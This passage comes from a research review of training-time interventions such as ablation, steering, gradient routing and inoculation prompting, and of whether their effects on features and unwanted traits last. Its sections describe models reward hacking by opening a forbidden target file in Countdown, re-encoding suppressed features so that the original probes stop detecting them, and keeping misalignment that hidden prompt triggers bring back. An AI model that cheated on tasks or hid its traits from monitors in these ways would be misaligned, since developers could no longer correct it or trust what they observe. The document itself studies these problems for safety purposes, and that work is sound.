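| Correlation ρ | Share of x_u's variance that the core features explain | Reliance on x_u, relative to before the ablation | Remaining share of the loss caused by the ablation | Reliance on an uncorrelated feature after the same time |
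|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.62 | 11.1% | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 0.58 | 6.4% | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 0.55 | 3.8% | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.53 | 2.1% | 0.85 |

At a correlation of 0.95, stopping at the right time keeps nearly half of the reduction in reliance while recovering about 98% of the lost performance. The window is also wide, since reliance doesn't reach 0.9 until about 17 times as long after the ablation as the right stopping time. But at a correlation of 0.5, stopping early is hardly better than for an uncorrelated feature (0.62 against 0.67).

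The benefit is largest when x_u and the core features nearly always agree, so it would barely show on ordinary data, only on the rare inputs where they disagree, such as a photo of a waterbird on land. These are often the inputs developers care about.

The researchers conclude from this that interventions are better suited to fine-tuning than to pretraining. Fine-tuning is short and may end between the two phases, while a run that continues to convergence restores the original reliance on x_u. In the terms used earlier, this is a recency effect, because it depends on how much training follows the start of the ablation, which t measures as the summed learning rate. An ablation near the end of pretraining, when the learning rate is low, could therefore also last until training ends, and a long fine-tuning run at a high learning rate might restore the reliance on x_u.

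The advice warrants caution because Fel and colleagues check early stopping only in the synthetic model, although they compare most of their theoretical predictions with experiments on vision and language models. The benefit also depends on leaving the projection in the finished network. Removing it at t_stop would reconnect the frozen encoding, and at a correlation of 0.95 the reliance on x_u would jump from 0.53 to 1.53 times its original level.

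### Refitting the ablation

One response to the rebuild is to periodically find the feature's new direction and ablate it. One experiment tested this in a small residual network with six core features, one unwanted feature, and one nonlinear block on each side of the projection. The network trained for 10,000 steps without an intervention and for another 6,000 with one. In five runs with different random seeds, the best achievable accuracy was 0.792 with the unwanted feature and 0.608 without it.

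With a fixed ablation, the network soon returned to the best accuracy, and by step 100 a refitted linear probe could read the unwanted feature perfectly. Ablating the rebuilt direction then did more damage than the first ablation had. During the first 1,000 steps, it cut accuracy to between 0.42 and 0.56, which is worse than having no access to the unwanted feature. This happens because, as in the worked example, the surviving unit carries both inputs, so removing it also removes the core feature. The two encodings slowly separate during training, and a fresh ablation in the last 2,000 steps left accuracy at 0.57 to 0.60. In this network, a second ablation is therefore more precise if it is done later.

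Refitting the ablation every 20 steps worked at first, keeping accuracy just after each refit near 0.61 for the first few hundred steps. By step 600 to 800, accuracy after a fresh ablation was within 0.01 of the best achievable value in every run. The network was using the unwanted feature as fully as before, but a linear probe could barely detect it (R² of 0.12 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect), while a nonlinear probe detected it almost perfectly (0.95 to 0.96). This recovery depends on a nonlinear layer above the ablation. When the researchers removed that layer and kept refitting, the ablations gradually destroyed the core features too, and accuracy fell to chance.

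It is less clear how frequent refitting must be to hide the rebuilt feature from linear probes. In a single-seed experiment, the probes could read the feature when refitting happened every 20 steps or less often, but not when it happened every 10 steps or more often. In the five-seed runs, refitting every 20 steps also hid the feature. A low probe score after frequent refitting is therefore poor evidence that the feature has gone. A better test is to apply a fresh ablation and compare the network's accuracy with the best it could achieve without the feature.

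### Where the result does not apply

The unwanted feature regrows only if E(δx_u) is nonzero, meaning the network's errors are still correlated with the feature. If using the feature no longer reduces the loss, training has no reason to rebuild it. Suppose the target in the worked example changes to y = x_c at the moment of ablation. The prediction is already x_c, so the error is zero and the weights don't change.

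This doesn't make the change permanent, though. Unit 2 receives no gradient while ablated, so it still copies x_u. Lifting the ablation brings back the old reliance in full until further training on the new data removes it. Without the ablation, the new data would have started to remove it immediately, so a plain ablation can preserve an old encoding that the new data would otherwise have erased.

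Training can also stop strengthening a feature while the data stay the same. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes how this happens in classifiers. Once one feature is enough to classify the examples correctly, too little gradient remains for the network to learn the others. Steering towards an unwanted trait can have a similar effect. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the gradient along the trait's direction and found that it changed from amplifying the trait to weakening it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) may describe a case where training did not rebuild an ablated feature. Projecting a set of persona directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning left no misaligned answers.

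Even when the loss rewards the feature, training may not rebuild it under a moderate penalty. In one of the vision experiments by Fel and colleagues, the network largely stopped encoding the unwanted feature.

The theory also assumes the network has finished training and already uses the feature, so it does not predict whether starting the ablation before the feature forms would delay the feature, move it elsewhere or prevent it.

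## Experiments that suppress an internal mechanism for part of pretraining

The calculation by Fel and colleagues starts with a finished network that already uses the unwanted feature, and predicts that training will rebuild the feature after it is removed. Other researchers have suppressed mechanisms in new networks before the mechanisms formed. In one such experiment, on the language model BERT, the mechanism did not appear even after the researchers stopped suppressing it.

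### Grammatical attention in BERT

BERT learns by filling in hidden words, using the context on both sides. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "The chef burned an expensive steak", one head might link "steak" to its verb, "burned", and another to its adjective, "expensive". In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this specialisation syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they find the head that best identifies each type of grammatical relation, then count how often these heads link a word to its correct grammatical parent.

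They trained BERT from scratch with three random seeds per setting. In ordinary training, this structure score jumps, and the loss drops steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon after the jump, the model improves on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5.

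This order of events suggests that BERT's grammar depends on the structure. But across 25 public BERT models with different random seeds, the structure score did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy. To find out whether the structure matters, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

γ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = max αᵢⱼ + max αⱼᵢ

L_MLM is the ordinary loss for predicting hidden words. For each word xᵢ, the inner sum covers the words xⱼ that depend on it grammatically. αᵢⱼ is the attention between the two words in one direction, and each maximum is taken over all heads and layers. A positive λ suppresses the structure, a negative λ promotes it, and a λ of zero removes the intervention.

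Because the maximum covers every head, the model can't avoid the penalty by moving the structure to a different head. But grammatically linked words are often adjacent, so the penalty probably also discourages attention to nearby text in general.

| Intervention | Loss at step 100,000 | BLiMP at step 100,000 | Loss at step 300,000 | BLiMP at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
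| Suppression for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |
| Suppression throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Promotion throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training worsened both BERT's loss and its grammar. This is much stronger evidence that BERT needs the structure than the order of events was. Promoting the structure throughout training worsened the loss even more but didn't harm grammar.

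Suppressing the mechanism for only the first 3,000 steps gave the lowest loss at step 100,000. The advantage was just 0.02, and Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because it had the lowest loss of the durations they tried, which tends to exaggerate a benefit. By step 300,000 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The models trained with the brief suppression still differed slightly from normal models in the probabilities they gave to words, by more than normal models with different seeds differed from each other.

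### Lifting the penalty at different steps

When the mechanism is suppressed, the loss starts to fall steeply at around step 6,000, much earlier than in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an alternative strategy that relies on the general content of a long passage instead of local grammar. At about that step, the suppressed model gets better at filling in hidden words in long stretches of text, and only later in short ones. Its attention also depends less on how close words are to each other.

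What happened after the researchers lifted the penalty depended on when they did it:

- If they lifted it well before the alternative strategy appeared, as in the 3,000-step runs, the grammatical structure formed sooner than usual and the jump in its score was larger.
- With longer suppression, the jump came later and was smaller.
- If they lifted it after the model had switched to the alternative strategy, there was no jump at all, and the loss stayed well above normal.
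- If they lifted it during the switch, the models came out worst on every measure, including BLiMP and a set of language-understanding tasks called GLUE.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a sudden transition is a critical point, when a bad optimiser step does unusual damage. Alternatively, a model released from suppression before the switch may still be able to build the grammatical structure, and one released afterwards may have a working substitute, while one released halfway through can no longer build the structure and has no working substitute. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

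They describe the blocking as long-term and compare it to a critical learning period, a term from work on networks that never fully recover from blurred images early in training. The evidence comes from checkpoints at step 100,000 and at 50,000 steps after the penalty was lifted. A normal BERT acquires the structure in about half that time, so the delay is serious, but it doesn't prove that the structure would never form. In an appendix, they also write that models learn the suppressed behaviour as soon as the penalty allows it, which fits the brief suppressions but not the long ones.

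Comparing every model 50,000 steps after its release gave much the same pattern as comparing them all at step 100,000. The differences therefore don't arise simply from the cause the recency hypothesis would suggest, that models released later had less time to recover.

Duration is harder to rule out because suppression always began at step 0, so a later release also meant a larger dose. Measured by summed learning rate, the dose grew faster than the number of steps, because the learning rate was still warming up over the first 10,000 steps. If the warmup was linear, 6,000 steps of suppression gave four times the dose of 3,000 steps. To separate timing from dose, researchers would need to apply equal doses at different points in training, such as before and after step 6,000.

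### Clamping circuits while they form

The alternative strategy in BERT is hard to identify, but researchers can control a mechanism more precisely in smaller networks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a method called clamping. At every training step, they replaced chosen activations with values they had set, while gradients continued to train the rest of the network. They took the idea from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists switch neurons on and off with light.

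Their transformers had two layers of attention heads and nothing else. Each input showed two handwritten characters with labels, then a third character of the same type as one of the first two, which the network had to label to match. Labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the network couldn't memorise them and had to use an induction circuit. During training, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time because the network was guessing between the two labels, then suddenly rose to almost 100%.

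A simple model shows why a circuit with several parts can form so abruptly. Suppose that the network's output is the product abc of three weights, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². The update to a is proportional to

(1 − abc)bc

If all three weights start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If b and c are clamped at their final value of 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Each part learns slowly until the others are in place, and then they all speed up together.

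Singh and colleagues clamped parts of the real circuit to see which of them were holding the others back. To keep the experiment simple, they left only one second-layer head active:

| Part supplied by the clamp | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| None | a long plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | a sharper fall, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
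| Copying the label to the output | a short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Finding the matching character | a smooth decline with no plateau |
| The previous-token step and copying | an almost smooth decline |

From this they identified three subcircuits. One passes on information about the previous token, one matches the current character to an earlier one, and one copies the earlier character's label. The data affect how quickly each forms. With more types of character, the matching subcircuit formed more slowly, and with more labels, the copying subcircuit did. Either change delayed the whole circuit. Researchers who want to intervene before a circuit forms therefore can't simply take the step number from a model trained on other data.

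Some of the experiments suppressed parts of the circuit instead of supplying them. When the researchers disabled all but one of the eight second-layer heads throughout training, the network still learned the task, but later, regardless of which head they left on. In another run, they forced one head to attend only to the wrong label, and the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one.

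The clamps stayed on throughout training, so these experiments show how an intervention affects when a circuit forms, but not whether that effect would last once the clamps were removed. The simple model predicts that a missing part should return quickly if the rest of its circuit is still in place. If b is held at 1 while a and c learn, and then returned to 0.1, its update is again 0.9, so it should learn quickly.

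### Did a competing strategy block the structure in BERT?

The linear model of Fel and colleagues differed from BERT in what it had learned before the intervention. Its upper layer already had large weights through which the returning feature could affect the output. BERT had never formed the grammatical structure when suppression began, so it had no existing circuit for the structure to rejoin. If not for this difference, the rebuild result would lead us to expect the structure to return, because BERT models without it had a higher loss.

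That can't be the full explanation, because a normal BERT also starts from nothing. Something about the suppressed models must have made the structure harder to learn than it is for a new network. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) also reports that, in a small model, a suppressed feature's recovery depends on which parts of the network can still learn.

Chen and colleagues think the alternative strategy had taken over. If the strategy already predicted many of the hidden words, fewer errors would remain to drive the learning of grammar. It may also have occupied attention heads that the grammatical structure would need.

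Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) tested a similar takeover directly in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, a follow-up to the clamping study. They used the same kind of network and task, but with 12,800 types of character, each with a permanent label. The network could now solve the task in two ways. It could find the matching character in the input and copy its label, as before, or it could look in the input for the label it had memorized for the final character.

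In ordinary training, the model first used matching, then switched to remembering. During the switch, the second layer barely changed, but the first-layer heads went from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The two strategies therefore shared the second layer and competed for the first.

To test whether remembering could block matching, the researchers trained a network on data that only remembering could solve, then continued training on the ordinary data from different checkpoints of that run. Matching still appeared for a while when they started from early checkpoints, but never when they started from later ones. As in BERT, a strategy could no longer emerge once a competing one had fully formed.

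However, ordinary training also ends in remembering, so there was no pressure on the later networks to switch to matching, whereas the BERT models seem to have been stuck with the worse strategy. This experiment therefore supports the idea that a takeover can prevent a mechanism from appearing, but not that it can keep a network from reaching a solution with a lower loss.

Singh and colleagues came closer to testing that in another experiment. They took the second layer from different checkpoints of the remembering-only run, froze it, and trained the rest of the network on data that required matching. The network learned to match when the frozen layer came from between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences, but not when it came from earlier or later. The second layer apparently becomes useful for both strategies and then specialises too far in one. But because it was frozen,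 we don't know whether further training could have adapted it.

This may also help explain why briefly suppressing the structure in BERT made it form faster. Chen and colleagues suggest that associations the model learned during the suppression later helped it learn grammar. A rival strategy could then help at first, because learning it builds parts that both strategies use, and interfere once it has specialised.

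The outcome of the competition also depends on the data. When Singh and colleagues made the matching character in the input identical to the final one, instead of another drawing of the same type, matching worked as well as remembering. Matching still appeared first, and this time it lasted. The same change preserved matching in a 12-layer transformer. Which strategy lasts therefore depends on both how fast each forms and how well each eventually does on the data, so the foundation and data hypotheses both seem partly right here.

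The takeover is a plausible but unproven explanation for BERT. Researchers could test it directly by disrupting the alternative strategy in a blocked model and checking whether the grammatical structure then forms.

### Interventions that start at different times

Chen and colleagues varied when suppression ended. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, varied when it started. They worked with ResNet-50, an image classifier, and penalised neurons that respond mainly to one class of image. Their selectivity index compares a neuron's average activation on its favourite class, μ_max, with its average on all the others, μ_rest:

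SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A neuron that averages 3 on pictures of one dog breed and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. In the early and middle layers, selectivity normally rises sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images) and falls over the next few.

A strong penalty on selectivity in these layers clearly reduced accuracy when applied from the start of training, but did little harm when it began after one to five epochs. The runs lasted 20 epochs and the penalty stayed on once it began, so delaying it by one epoch only shortened it from 20 epochs to 19. That difference can hardly explain the result, which makes this one of the cleanest demonstrations that the penalty's start time matters.

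But when Ranadive and colleagues applied the penalty for only the first four epochs, accuracy returned to normal by epoch 20. They don't report whether the selective neurons also returned or the network learned to do without them. Either way, an intervention made when a network is most sensitive to it need not have lasting effects.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) compares early and late attempts to make a language model keep a rule that it would otherwise lose during pretraining. The intervention was a temporary, concentrated dose of training data for the rule, rather than a change to its internal mechanism. None of the three early runs or three late runs produced a lasting recovery. In one early run, accuracy on the rule's test cases reached 100% during the dose and collapsed after it ended. The researchers also planned to compare the underlying mechanism between the early and late runs, but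 their measurement worked in only one of the three early runs.

### Gradient routing

None of these experiments involves a behaviour that a safety team would want to change, and the networks are small. Singh and colleagues could train one of their 2024 models on a laptop in about seven minutes. Gradient routing is closer to a practical safety method. It deals with re-encoding by letting the network learn a capability in a region that researchers can delete later, rather than suppressing the capability during training.

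Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which weights each piece of data can update. For an activation h and a mask m between 0 and 1, the network computes

h′ = mh + (1 − m) stop(h)

where stop(h) has the same value as h but lets no gradient through. The output is therefore unchanged, but with m = 0 the data cannot train the weights that produced h. By using different masks for different data, the researchers can direct everything the network learns about viruses, say, into a few chosen neurons.

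They first tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, trying to remove its knowledge of stories about forests and trees. They added extra neurons, routed the forest stories to them during training, and then deleted those neurons. To see whether the knowledge came back, they retrained the model on 64 forest stories. Routing resisted relearning better than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data when only some of the forest stories were labelled, but leaving them out worked best when all were labelled. Routing also made the model somewhat worse at other stories.

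Routing can work with incomplete labels because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the chosen neurons have learned something about forests, they also help to predict the unlabelled forest stories. That leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, which weakens the training signal for it to learn the same thing. In terms of the earlier mathematics, the errors are no longer strongly correlated with the feature outside the chosen region. Preventative steering relies on much the same effect.

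In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". They deleted the chosen neurons, briefly trained the model on general web text to repair the damage, and then trained it for 20 steps on two passages from a set of texts on hazardous biology. Its loss on other texts from that set was still 0.182 above the original level, while its loss on general web text was 0.032 above. The removal therefore lasted through this retraining, although training on two passages is a very mild attempt to restore the capability.

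Cloud and colleagues routed data from the start of training and compared routing with other methods, but they did not compare early routing with late routing. However, absorption suggests that starting early should help, because the rest of the network could otherwise learn the capability before the chosen neurons do.

Later work extends the method. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also confines knowledge to chosen weights during pretraining, and reports that removing the knowledge this way withstands fine-tuning meant to restore it, while conventional unlearning after training does not. This is some evidence for early intervention, but the two approaches differ in method as well as timing. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives each restricted subject its own small modules alongside the main network, so developers can switch capabilities on or off in a single model. A direct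 test of timing would start the same routing at several points in pretraining, delete the chosen weights at the end, and measure how much retraining each model needs to recover the capability.

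## Experiments that steer or ablate features during fine-tuning

Researchers trying to keep unwanted traits such as malice, flattery and cheating out of a model mostly intervene during fine-tuning rather than pretraining. They typically apply the intervention from the first update to the last, then remove it and test the model immediately. These experiments show that a change can persist after the intervention is removed, but not whether it would persist through more training.

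### How a temporary vector changes the weights

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), adds the direction of an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning. A small calculation shows why the trait is weaker once the vector is gone. Let s be the strength of the trait that the weights themselves produce along the direction, and ε the strength that steering adds. Suppose that the training data fit best at a total strength of 3. With the loss ½(s + ε − 3)², each update is

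s ← s − η(s + ε − 3)

Without steering, training moves a model from s = 0 to s = 3. With ε = 2, the steering vector contributes 2 of that 3, so s settles at 1, and the model has a strength of 1 once the vector is removed. With ε = 4, s would settle at −1, below where it started.

The gap closes again if training continues on the same data without the vector. With η = 0.1 it shrinks by a tenth at each update, from 2 to 0.70 after ten updates. In a run of 100 updates, it therefore matters a great deal which updates have the vector:

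| Updates with steering (ε = 2) | Strength of the trait at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 3.00 |
| 1–50 | 2.99 |
| 51–100 | 1.01 |
| 1–100 | 1.00 |

This is a pure recency effect. But the calculation assumes a constant learning rate and a single best value of s, so it excludes the possibility that early steering could send training towards a different solution.

### Steering a fresh model and one that already has the trait

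Grant and colleagues tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. They fine-tuned it on 4,681 answers full of malicious advice and had a judge model score its "evil" from 0 to 100 on other questions. Without a defence, the score rose from 0 to 91.7. When they added the evil vector at one layer throughout the 439 updates and then removed it, the model scored 63.3 at strength 1, 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9. With a random vector of the same length, the score was still 98% of the undefended score.

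High strengths also block harmless learning. In a version of the data with every answer in capital letters, the undefended model wrote 99% of its letters in capitals. This fell to 51% with steering at strength 2 and to 9% at strength 9.

The group compared steering with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction such as "show malice in your answers" to the training examples and leaves it out after training. They also ran both methods on models that had learned the trait in an earlier round of fine-tuning. In the table, each example in the prompting runs has one of three instructions, chosen at random, and the steering strength is 2.

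| Model at the start | Score at the start | After fine-tuning, no defence | With steering | With prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, very malicious data | 0 | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Already trained on those data | 91.7 | 91.4 | 30.4 | 90.7 |
| Fresh, moderately malicious data | 0 | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Already trained on those data | 34.3 | 30.3 | 2.1 | 29.9 |

This is close to a test of onset. Steering lasts for 439 updates in both cases, but in one of them the model first learns the trait for another 439 updates. For steering, the late start made almost no difference. On the very malicious data, the reductions in the two cases differed by at most 2.8 points at every strength tested in both. The calculation above gives the same result, because s settles at 3 − ε wherever it starts.

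Inoculation prompting prevented the trait when it began before the model had learned it, but barely reduced the trait afterward. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better than three, and it reduced the trait more in models that had spent less time learning it. Compared with continuing without a defence, it lowered the score by 10.4 points when introduced after 100 updates, 8.7 after 146 and 4.8 after 439. The random seed also changed between these runs, so timing may not explain the whole trend. Grant and colleagues suggest that a model which already has the trait predicts the malicious answers well without any prompt, which leaves little error for the prompt to account for. Steering, by contrast, creates error by adding more of the trait than is needed to fit the data.

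Measurements inside the runs suggest that most of the effect comes from the early updates. The researchers computed the cosine between the trait's direction and the change in activations that gradient descent favours. With the vector in place, it was −0.0226 at the start, which means pressure against the trait, and only −0.0040 at the end. The evil score also plateaued early under steering, whereas it rose throughout under prompting. In the capital-letters data, prompting held the score to 9% of the undefended level after one pass through the data but to 35% after three, so the protection was wearing off even with the prompts still in place. These results don't show that the vector can be safely removed once the score plateaus. The pressure may have faded because the weights had adapted to the vector, in which case removing it would bring back pressure towards the trait.

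After training, with the steering vector removed, the steered model's activations lay 7.0 units further from the evil direction than the original model's, yet the steered model scored 33.3 and the original scored 0. Training must have put some of the trait into the weights without shifting the activations toward that direction.

### Ablating the concept instead

Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) removes a concept during training instead of supplying it. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the method projects activations away from a set of concept directions in both the forward and backward passes. After training, researchers remove the projection and the model runs normally.

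In the two-layer network described earlier, lifting an ablation reconnected the feature's old encoding. An ordinary chat model rarely acts on an "evil" feature, so lifting the ablation should do little harm unless the model had already learned the trait. Like inoculation prompting, ablation should then prevent a trait better than it cures one. This is only a prediction based on a very simple network.

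Grant and colleagues have some evidence on what blocking the gradient alone can do. For one pass through the malicious data, they deleted the gradient's component along the evil direction at every layer, without touching the forward pass. The score was 89.6, against 90.0 for ordinary training. Reversing the component so that it always worked against the trait gave 0.5, and forcing it towards the trait on harmless data gave 97.7. So the direction has real influence on what the model learns, but the model can acquire the trait perfectly well without any direct push along it. (Forcing the sign for longer than one pass wrecked the model's coherence, which rules it out as a practical defence.)

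The results for ablation are mixed. The study of persona subspaces described earlier found no misaligned answers with ablation. But over the nine tasks that Riché and colleagues used, concept ablation gave a worse average trade-off than preventative steering between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one.

### Explaining a concept away

*Anatomy of Post-Training* treats steering, prompting, data filtering and changes to the reward as versions of one operation. The argument starts from a standard result about training that maximises a reward r while penalising departures from the original model π₀. With β for the strength of the penalty, the best possible model gives a response y to a prompt x the probability

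π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose the reward is a sum of separate contributions from concepts such as accuracy, politeness and flattery. If flattery contributes 0.2 and β is 0.1, then a flattering response becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely relative to an equally good response without flattery. Feature-based reward shaping removes that incentive by subtracting the feature's score s_u:

r′ = r − λs_u

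If λs_u is 0.2, the factor falls to 1. If it is 0.3, the factor falls to 0.37 and training discourages flattery. Steering and prompting don't change the reward. They make flattery more likely under π₀ during training, so the weights have less of it to learn.

On this account, the change comes from the training objective, so there is no reason to expect it to last once the objective reverts. If a developer restored the original reward and trained for long enough, the best model under that reward would again favour flattery by a factor of 7.4.

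Two of the "explaining away" account's assumptions don't fully hold. The first is that the intervention makes the malicious training answers easier to predict. Grant and colleagues found that inoculation prompts do this, cutting the loss from 3.70 to 3.36 nats per token. But steering at strength 2 raised the loss to 3.97, and the defence kept improving at strengths that raised the loss, so the account fits prompting better than effective steering. The second assumption is that concepts are independent. *Anatomy of Post-Training* reports that targeting one formatting habit, such as bold text, usually reduced others too, such as tables and emoji.

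Steering, inoculation prompting, reward shaping and token filtering were tested on deliberately poisoned data. In the supervised stage of training Llama 3.1 8B, the responses to 5% of the prompts were rewritten to show an unwanted trait. In the preference stage, 5% of the prompts got new pairs in which the preferred response showed the trait and the rejected one didn't. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict and mentioning goblins, which happened in half of all answers on one set of test questions. Steering, inoculation prompting and reward shaping during post-training all reduced the traits substantially. Filtering out individual tokens worked less reliably for diffuse traits such as overconfidence, which aren't tied to particular words.

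### Steering on the preferred response

A more realistic case shows how training can work around a vector. Preference training on Dolci, the open dataset behind Olmo 3, makes models refuse fewer harmful requests because the preferred response in some pairs complies. To strengthen refusal, the researchers first applied a refusal vector while the model processed preferred responses, but this worked poorly. After training, the same vector had less effect on the model's refusals than it had before. A vector recomputed from the trained model was also weaker, but the drop was smaller.

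They attribute this to the vector and the data pushing the model in opposite directions, so that gradient descent favored changes that reduced the vector's effect. They then steered towards refusal on the *rejected* responses instead. In this setup, the vector accounts for the refusals that the data mark as bad, so there is less pressure to train refusal out of the weights. This worked better and left the refusal direction usable.

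Reward shaping gave the most consistent results across four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It raised refusals of harmful requests without a matching rise in refusals of harmless ones. The researchers point out that changing the loss leaves open how gradient descent reduces it, while steering imposes a particular change at a particular layer.

Every method worked poorly when the data contained little sign of the concept. The researchers tried to prevent four narrow habits, including flattery in answers about physics and invented links on sensitive topics. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable.

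### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Fel and colleagues studied a harder version of that problem. Olmo 3 7B becomes much more sycophantic during preference training, giving in more often when a user objects to its answer to a factual question. Yet a judge model classified under 1% of the training responses as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected responses than preferred ones. The likely source is the difference between the two models that wrote the pairs. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote most preferred responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses, and the larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic.

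The group penalised the model's *reliance* on sycophancy. Let m be the margin by which the model favours the preferred response, z the activation at a chosen layer and v the sycophancy direction. The penalty is the average of

[(∇m·v)(z·v)]²

The first factor measures how much the margin would change if the activation moved along v, and the second measures how far along v the activation lies. Their product is zero if moving along v does not change the margin, even if the model still represents sycophancy.

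With this penalty, the model kept almost all the benefits of preference training, while its sycophancy stayed near its level before that training. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering did moderately well. Data filtering, inoculation prompting and reward shaping did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy simply because the model learns less of everything. These three methods may have done worse because they need visible examples of the trait to act on.

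Most of the re-encoding happened in the first steps of training and then levelled off. By the end, the original probe's score at detecting sycophancy had fallen from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe scored perfectly throughout. The penalised model therefore still represents sycophancy, and further preference training on the same pairs without the penalty could presumably train it to use that representation in its responses.

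In experiments on bird photographs, penalizing a fixed background direction led the encoder to represent the background along a new one. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this change, and accuracy on the hardest images rose from about 85% to 95%.

### Cheating at Countdown

The experiment that tracked changes over time in the most detail used reinforcement learning. Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The target was in a file named target.txt, which the model was instructed not to open. The model could also earn full reward honestly, by discovering that the target was always the lowest number in the range it was given.

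Under ordinary training, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solutions fell to zero. The group then scored each attempt along a direction for prohibited actions and subtracted that score from the reward. Cheating almost disappeared within about ten updates, and by the end the model solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. Subtracting a score along a random direction made no difference. Discarding the attempts that cheated worked in only one of three runs.

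The speed of the takeover suggests a reason why onset would matter here. Training compares the attempts in a group of 32, and the researchers scaled the penalty for each group by

λ_g = λ min(1, σ_g/σ_ref)

where σ_g is the spread of rewards in the group and σ_ref is the spread at the beginning of training. If all 32 attempts open the file and succeed at the first try, they earn the same reward, σ_g is zero and the penalty vanishes. Even without this scaling, the group would contain no honest attempt to favour. A penalty that starts at update 20 might then do almost nothing, although the same penalty at update 0 prevents the problem. Fel and colleagues did not vary the start, so this is only what their formula implies.

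They did follow the probes from update to update, here and in a separate experiment on harmful answers. Whether gradients could pass through the probe's score into the activations mattered most. If they can, training can lower the score by moving the representation away from the probe; otherwise, it can only change which responses the model tends to produce. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

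| Behaviour | Gradients pass through the score? | Updates | Original probe, before | Original probe, after | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the file | Yes | 150 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Opening the file | No | 150 | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | Yes | 50 | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmful answers, one model | Yes | 400 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |

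At 400 updates, the original probe ranked harmful answers *below* safe ones. The models' behaviour didn't reveal this, since cheating stayed suppressed in the Countdown runs whether or not the probe still worked. A team that stopped intervening and used the same probe to watch for a relapse could easily miss one.

The honest behaviour carried over to a new task, chess puzzles in which a forbidden file contained the best move. The original model opened the file in 30% of attempts, and the model given ordinary Countdown training opened it in 99%. Models trained with the penalty opened it in at most 0.4%. The experiment involved no training on chess, so it shows that the change generalises but doesn't test whether it survives new learning.

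### Inoculation adapters and hidden triggers

A change can also fail without any further training, if the trait is in the weights and the tests don't trigger it. Riché and colleagues tested for this in models trained with inoculation prompting. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, makes a model malicious in general. The inoculated models seemed much less malicious under ordinary instructions, but the malice returned under instructions that resembled the training prompt, including one that said the assistant was *not* malicious.

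Their alternative, an inoculation adapter, is a small set of extra weights that produces the unwanted trait. The researchers first train the adapter on examples of the trait alone. They then freeze it and keep it attached while they train a second adapter on the real data, which contain both the wanted and the unwanted trait. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second. The method follows the same logic as preventative steering, except that a trained adapter supplies the trait instead of a fixed vector.

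One task used the extreme-sports advice translated into French, to teach the model French without the malice. The basic adapter reduced the malice more than prompting did and kept about as much French. The researchers checked three tasks for triggers of the kind described above and found that the adapter had added none. An automated search also found none. Versions that let the model adjust the adapter's strength during training kept more of the desired traits but brought back some triggers.

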